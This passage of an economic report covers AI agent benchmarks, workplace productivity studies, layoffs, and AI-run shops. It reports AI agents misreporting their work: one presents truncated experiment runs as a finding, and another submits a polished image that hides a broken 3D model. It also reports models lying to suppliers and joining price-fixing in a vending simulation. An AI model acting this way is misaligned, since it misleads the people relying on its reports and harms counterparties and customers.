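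By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had produced acceptable results on 15.8% of projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 240 projects, that is an increase from 6 acceptable results for Manus to 38 for Fable 5. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the 95% intervals are about 1% to 5% for Manus and about 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so chance can't explain the rise.

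Part of the improvement may come from better elicitation, though. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a full Linux desktop and work for up to 24 hours. A second AI reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The budget for each project also rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The improvement is still real, because customers can use the same tools.

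Fable 5's failures look better than models' failures did a year earlier. One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images in two colors of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the crude prongs holding the stone made it unprofessional. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

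The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that repeatedly made that kind of mistake. Although the judge had been tuned to match human verdicts on older models, it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, two to three times the rates that human graders had found. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated grading can track relative progress, but it can badly overstate how much work is good enough to sell.

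### Work inside one organization

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, developed its test from an earlier experiment. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers gave AI agents tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. In October 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six models and 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

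Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each meeting 65% of the items on a rubric that describes what Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that managers would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, raised the limit and run the experiment again. GPT-6 Astra instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The code worked and the write-up had a clear result, but the result was wrong, and a reader could discover this only by asking why the answers were missing.

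Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic after seeing many of Epoch's past ones, which are clean and simple. The feedback view predicts this pattern, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether a chart is too busy.

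Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65% therefore leaves out work that models already do well. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the score could stay low even as AI takes over more of the job.

In November, OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard. The two claims conflict when applied to Epoch's work, but they can both be true if a typical customer asks for less than Epoch does.

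### Why meeting 65% of the requirements can mean finishing almost nothing

Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is:

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%

On these assumptions, the model would need to meet each requirement about 93% of the time to finish half of its tasks. The same improvement adds more finished tasks when the model is already more reliable. Going from 65% to 80% raises the share of finished tasks from 1.3% to 11%, while going from 80% to 95% raises it from 11% to 60%. A model could improve steadily for years while finishing almost no tasks, then start finishing most of them within a few months.

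Real errors aren't independent, because one mistake often causes several others. For example, GPT-6 Astra's low token limit spoiled the data and therefore the conclusions drawn from it. When errors cluster, more tasks have none. In the extreme case, a misunderstanding makes the model fail all ten requirements in 35% of tasks, and it meets all ten in the rest. It still meets 65% of requirements on average, but it now completes 65% of its tasks instead of 1.3%.

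Requirements also differ in difficulty, and this works in the opposite direction. If six of the ten are easy, with a 95% success rate, and four are hard, with a 20% success rate, the average is again 65%. But even if the errors are independent, the chance of meeting all ten falls to:

0.95⁶ × 0.20⁴ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

Epoch's results look more like this case. Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be earning points on the easier items, such as suggesting promising research directions, while failing at the harder task of turning those directions into runnable experiments.

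Other tests of complete work have found a similar gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of 91 knowledge-work tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources.

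### What each test leaves out

The same models scored much higher on some tests than on others, so the difference must come from the work and the way people judged it, not from the choice of models. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Fable 5 scored 65.3% on Mercor's new tasks and 15.8% on the freelance projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks |
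|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Single deliverables from 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects in 23 categories | 11 tasks from one research organization |
| Background supplied | Full instructions and the files needed | The client's brief and files | About what a new employee would get |
| Standard | As good as a professional's version | Acceptable to a reasonable client, and as good as the freelancer's version | Every item expected of an employee |
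| Visual work | Some, mainly slides and documents | A large part | One of five areas |
| Questions and revisions | None | None | None |

Freelance projects take people longer, but length doesn't seem to fully explain why models do worse on them. Models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but their success rate on the RLI did not fall with the time a project had taken the freelancer. A single "time horizon" therefore describes RLI work badly. Agents can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

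The kind of work probably matters more. An architect's plans or an animated advertisement require an agent to operate specialist software and notice when something looks wrong. An agent can be bad at both and still write a good contract, so the 15.8% figure doesn't mean that AI can do only about a sixth of office work. Nor is it the share of all freelance work that AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking with clients, physical labor or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking.

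GDPval's tasks are easier because they are explained well. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was needed. Clients may also not know what to ask for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of tax work in which a woman had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of her gain. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting that rule around the end of August 2027, so delaying the sale past then could be very expensive. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but this one is familiar from ordinary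 professional life.

Clients can't change their minds in any of the three main tests. In real work, the customer for an animated advertisement might watch the first version and decide that it should be funnier. Leaving out this back-and-forth could inflate models' scores, because models never have to reconcile contradictory requests. It could also lower their scores, because they can't ask a question before starting or fix a ring's prongs after the client complains. A model can redo its work at any hour without objecting, so the gap with freelancers might be smaller in a test with several rounds of feedback.

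A test's designers also choose which work it covers. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, consists of 206 tasks in fields where its makers expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law, finance and biology. When it came out in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Safety filters lower these scores somewhat by blocking work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, so a model that scores low may still be useful in an ordinary office.

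### The cost of a deliverable and of checking it

Models produce deliverables for very little money. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured the time, cost and energy that five openly available models needed for the 220 public GDPval tasks. The table combines two of its results with averages from the original GDPval study.

| Step in a GDPval task | Time, in minutes | Cost |
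|---|---|---|
| A professional does the work | 404 | $361 |
| A professional checks a model's work | 109 | $86 |
| GPT-5 does the work | about 4.5 | about $0.76 |
| GLM 5.2 does the work | 22.7 | $1.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B does the work | 7.7 | $0.86 |

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if a professional let GPT-5 try each task once, checked the result, and did the job from scratch whenever it was worse than their own work would have been. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so the professional would have to redo the other 61%:

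4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves only 44 of the 404 minutes, although GPT-5 works about 90 times as fast as the professional. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would take longer than working without AI. A model has to win at least 27% of the time (109 ÷ 404) for trying it to save time.

Even if the model's work were always good enough, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking it, so better models alone could make the whole job only about 3.6 times as fast. Going faster would require quicker checks or enough trust to skip some of them. The estimate understates the benefit of using a model in some ways, because professionals' own work often needs checking too, and some of the rejected deliverables would need only small repairs. But it also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes that nobody catches, which would reduce the benefit.

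Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2, the most productive of their five models, saved experts an average of 1.64 hours (98 minutes) per task. It used about as much electricity as a laptop does in four hours. They counted a failed attempt as saving nothing, but did not subtract the time needed to review the model's work. In the GDPval study, a check took 109 minutes. The two studies used different weightings and records of experts' time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking everything could take up all the time saved. The AI judge that decided which deliverables were good enough agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. If it was as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, the true saving would be even smaller.

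For freelance projects, even the cost of running the model can matter. If Fable 5 used its full budget of $150 on every project and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 per project from a freelancer. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so $950 is an upper bound. But the client would also have to review about six attempts to find each acceptable one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has argued that customers should judge models by their price per task, and TechRepublic explains that an expensive model can cost less overall if it needs fewer retries and corrections. A client who knew which projects suited AI could also avoid most of the failed attempts.

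All these comparisons are with professionals working without AI, but many professionals now use it. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used Claude. Those experts finished about 23% faster than experts without AI, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of unassisted experts. It also saved 65% less expert time per unit of energy. But when GLM 5.2 matched an assisted expert, it took about 84% less time than the expert did.

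## Whether this ability raises output in firms and the economy

A model that halves the time needed to write a report may not raise a firm's output, because the writer may spend the saved hours checking the draft, waiting for a manager to approve it, or taking breaks. In experiments, AI often makes people considerably faster at single tasks. The savings look much smaller when spread over a whole working week, and they are hard to find in company accounts or national statistics.

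### Experiments with workers

In one of the first large workplace studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gradually gave them an assistant based on GPT. They compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports no significant help for the most skilled. The assistant may have given weaker agents knowledge that the better ones already had.

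A similar assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba made the best agents worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company randomly gave some agents a tool that diagnosed a customer's problem and suggested a reply, which agents could edit or ignore. On average, the tool helped agents finish chats faster and earn higher ratings, and weaker agents gained the most. The number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days showed no clear change. Among the top fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and more customers came back. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the tool. Alibaba developed it in 2023, so a current model might give better suggestions, though it could still interrupt a skilled agent's routine.

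Experienced programmers also lost time with early AI tools. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, had 16 open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

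Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, or 26 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 8 of 80 hours, or 10%. The trial was also less accurate for people who ran several AI agents at once, since they often worked on something else while they waited.

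Two other experiments looked at who benefits. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and paid them according to how well they did. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained much more. Education still mattered in a later exercise without AI, so the assistant had narrowed the gap in what people delivered more than the gap in what they could do alone. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject. Those who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit.

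AI companies report much larger increases, at least in the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI asked AI judges how long each day's work by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. The judges estimated more than 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

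### From a faster task to a working week

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 20% of that time on tasks where a model saves 30%:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6% of total working time

The analyst saves 2.4 hours a week before checking the model's work. If checking takes an hour, the saving falls to 1.4 hours, or 3.5% of a 40-hour week. If it takes 2.4 hours, the analyst saves no time.

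The effect on output depends just as much on how the analyst uses the saved time. If checking takes no time, the work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 37.6 hours. Filling the other 2.4 hours with work at the same pace raises output by 2.4 ÷ 37.6, or about 6.4%. Filling half of them raises it by 3.2%, and filling none leaves it unchanged.

Surveys suggest time savings of this size or smaller. In an early US survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people reported savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that AI reduced Korean workers' working time by 3.8%. But output rose hardly any more among workers who saved more time than among others. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the workday. This benefits workers but gives their employers little extra output to sell.

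### How many people and firms use AI

Published adoption rates differ widely because surveys count different things. The table combines Census Bureau figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a survey of executives in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), and a survey of adults aged 18 to 64 in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

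| Survey | What it measures in the US | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, latest figure | Business establishments that use AI | 25.0% |
| Executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that use AI | 78% |
| St. Louis Fed, May 2026 | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45% |
| St. Louis Fed, August 2024 | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 33% |
| St. Louis Fed, May 2026 | Adults who use generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62% |

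Firm size explains part of the gap between the Census Bureau's and the Atlanta Fed's figures for business use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's data used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Atlanta Fed's 78% is the share of the labor force working at firms with AI, according to a Federal Reserve note summarized by TechInformed. Respondents may also differ in how much they know about their company's AI use, or may want to sound up to date.

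Business use of AI is growing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 17% to 20% of businesses between December and May. Comparisons with 2025 are harder because in November of that year the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Most of this use is still light. Executives in the NBER survey used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. In 40% of occupations, at least half of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of individual tasks reach that level, according to the St. Louis Fed. Medical secretaries use it far less than their work would suggest (17%, against a predicted 61%), probably because they handle sensitive records. But some firms have begun to replace people's work with AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates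 tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or others used to give to a coworker or contractor.

### Productivity and pay

In the NBER survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 89% reported that AI had no effect on output per worker over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity was 0.29%.

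Executives may also overestimate the gains they do see. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US finance chiefs and other senior executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The executives thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 2% at large firms and 1.7% at smaller ones, but their own estimates of AI's effect on revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may come later, or that revenue doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. A faster tool may also feel more productive than it is.

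On average, executives in the four countries expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Such forecasts warrant some caution. In a US government study reported by TechInformed, firms had become good at predicting whether they would use AI, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it didn't reliably match what later happened in their industries.

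U.S. productivity has grown faster lately. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter alone, the fastest since 2020. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

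These figures are too imprecise to isolate an AI effect of the expected size. If the 1.4% of work hours saved in the early US survey had all become extra output over two years, annual growth would have been about 0.7 points higher. In a single revision, the bureau raised its estimate for the latest year by almost half that amount, from 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. It raised its estimate for the quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%.

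Comparing industries gives a better clue. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent gains. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher. But charts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) show that adoption explained only 19% of the differences in growth between industries, and 3% of the differences in how much their contributions to national productivity growth changed. AI may not have caused even the 19%, since software firms adopt AI early and were growing quickly for other reasons.

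Workers have received little of the recent growth. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect this if AI were replacing labor, but many other things affect the labor share, and the bureau doesn't estimate AI's effect on it.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Most reported figures for AI job losses come from employers' own explanations. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts and records the reason each employer gives. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). Total announced cuts were nevertheless 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

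Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this count doesn't independently measure what caused the cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has said that even where AI isn't replacing jobs, it is taking the money for them. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centers can therefore appear in the count even though no model does their work.

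The monthly figures also vary too much to reflect what models can do. Lichtenberg reports 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May and 1,265 in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts the November share at 28% of 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, with insurers and makers of consumer goods now among those blaming AI. Some announcements are plans for years ahead, such as Procter & Gamble's intention to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

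The count can also be too low, because it misses jobs that employers never advertise and people they don't replace. Executives in the NBER survey expected about two-thirds of AI's reduction in employment to come from hiring less, which would affect young people first. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate from an August 2026 Stanford study that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

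Estimates of the total effect remain small. In June, the bank Goldman Sachs estimated from its own model that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce US employment by about 500,000 in 2026, or less than 0.4%. So far, AI may have affected employment more through construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that jobs connected with building data centers have grown by 319,000 more than trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished and do not depend on how well models work.

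### Why tests and statistics disagree

Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 464* that he finds it increasingly hard to reconcile AI's progress with an economy that stays the same. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells the models, but economists faced the same puzzle with earlier computers. Fortune quotes Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

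One explanation is that the models' work still isn't good enough. The best agent in the July 2026 freelance test completed fewer than one project in six to a professional standard, and a firm still needs its designer if a model can do only most of the job. If this is the main reason, checking and fixing the models' work should use up most of the time saved. The Alibaba result partly fits this explanation, since faster replies didn't solve more customers' problems.

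Another explanation is that firms haven't reorganized to use what models can already do. The Korean workers saved time, but nobody had arranged more work to fill it. Many firms have also spent very little on AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on it in 2026. Larger staffing changes may come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If this explanation is right, firms that redesign jobs around AI should outperform competitors with the same software.

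The gains may also exist without appearing in the statistics. Alibaba's customers got faster help and rated it more highly, but a retailer doesn't charge more for better help with a refund. If competing firms all improve their service this way and keep their prices the same, customers benefit but measured output per hour hardly changes. Revenue from a new product can also arrive a year or more after the work that created it. But poor measurement can't easily explain everything, because a firm would notice if it needed fewer hours to do the same work.

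Data from inside firms could distinguish these explanations, but national averages can't. An insurer might randomly divide 90 claims offices into three groups. The first would work as before, the second would get a model, and the third would get the same model plus permission for junior staff to settle small claims without a manager. For a year, the insurer would record the hours spent on each claim, including checking, as well as the number of claims customers reopened, customer satisfaction and each office's revenue.

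If the second and third groups both drafted letters faster but lost the time saved to corrections and reopened claims, the problem would be the model's work. If only the third group settled more claims correctly per hour, the problem would be the old approval process. If customers in both groups got faster and more accurate decisions while revenue per hour stayed the same, ordinary productivity figures would not reflect a real improvement.

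## Selling, negotiating and running a business

A model that runs its own business needs both persuasion and economic productivity to find customers, bargain with suppliers and turn down bad offers, but it doesn't have to wait for an employer to reorganize around it. Models are very good at steering shoppers who are already talking with them. The best ones make money in simulated shops, but most models that have served real customers have lost money.

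### Recommending a sponsor's product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others told a chatbot what they wanted to read, and the chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, recommended books. The last column counts people who noticed no bias as 0% accurate.

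| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

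People picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first made little difference, with or without a chatbot, so the large effect came from what the models wrote. They described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, and added caveats to the others. They rarely invented facts. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

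Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The chatbots therefore changed which book people picked without making more people want one. That is still valuable to a sponsor. If 35% of people keep their book, whichever one they chose, the sponsors' sales per 100 shoppers are:

Search engine: 100 × 0.224 × 0.35 ≈ 8

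Persuasive chatbot: 100 × 0.612 × 0.35 ≈ 21

The extra 13 sales replace sales of other books. Most participants cared so little about their choice that they gave it up for a dollar, and someone spending $900 on a laptop may be harder to steer. Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbots with a search engine rather than a human bookseller, but chatbots did outdo human advisers in the index-fund experiment.

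Models have a smaller lead over people in one-way advertisements. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that advertisements tailored to people's personalities did about equally well whether a model or a person wrote them. In a second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used general techniques such as appeals to authority and scarcity, and people preferred the models' versions 59.1% of the time. That preference fell by 21.2 points when people correctly guessed that AI had written the advertisement. People may also like an advertisement without buying the product.

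### Models bargaining with each other

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents representing the employees then bargained with one another without human help. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

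The company also ran three versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was $20.05. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

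People didn't notice when they had the weaker model, and they rated its deals just as fair as the stronger model's. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

In political conversations, by contrast, much larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones. Bargaining may depend more on judging what something is worth and refusing to go lower, which stronger models could do better without being more eloquent. But the bargaining comparison covered only two models from one developer, in a friendly market of colleagues. No people bargained, so it doesn't show whether either model would beat an experienced human haggler.

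### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simple business, a simulated vending machine, for a long time. Each step was easy, but performance often deteriorated as the steps accumulated. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. In some runs the model fell into a "meltdown" loop and stopped running the business sensibly. These failures didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its earlier messages, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

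In the harder successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks its vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the model's final bank balance.

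In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. These scores leave out the cost of running the model, which was $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what Astra earned. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on Epoch AI's tasks, but Fable made only $5,422 here, about a third as much as Astra, so skill at an organization's assignments evidently doesn't guarantee skill at running a shop.

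The most successful models work steadily all year and find goods at low prices, often by negotiating. Some also lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and made the most money, so a model can bargain well without lying.

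Models also influence their competitors in a version of the test where several run vending machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

The simulation leaves out one of the hardest parts of business, which is attracting customers. Its sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Five other tests listed in *AutoVend* (2026) put models in charge of simulated online shops or a supermarket, and most such tests also score the model mainly on its financial results.

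### Claude's office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system.

Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Other customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes that it then offered for less than it had paid. An employee questioned giving a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

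The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare. The most useful changes were mundane ones that let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second Claude, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

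Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after another six months he doubted humans could do much better. That may be true of an office refrigerator, whose customers walk past it every day. But his company has an interest in the answer, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

### Why a good persuader can be easy to persuade

Even the improved Claudius was easy to fool. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote on what to call the chief executive, someone claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department, and Claudius announced that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked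 the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Resisting persuasion is a different skill from persuading, because it requires deciding what to believe and when to refuse, often with no way to check the other person's story. Training may improve one skill at the expense of the other. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful led it to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. Warmth can help win over customers, but it is a weakness when they ask for free products.

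Resisting persuasion also has to work more reliably than persuading does. A salesperson who fails to persuade half the customers can still do well. But if a shop makes $1 on each of 100 drinks, one customer who talks the seller into giving away a $100 item wipes out the profit, and others may copy the trick.

Some newer models have overcorrected. In the vending simulation, Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. Real customers still test AI shopkeepers constantly. At a San Francisco store run by an agent named Luna, the human at the register told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that customers try to bargain for a discount more consistently than they do anything else.

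### Businesses that have to find their own customers

Andon Labs also put Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Futurism reports that the agent hired staff and ordered supplies, including thousands of rubber gloves, while people prepared the food. Gemini spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000, according to a company talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026). A GPT model then took over, and results improved modestly.

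In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to come up with a business as well as run it. Three models each started five real businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports the results in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
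| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

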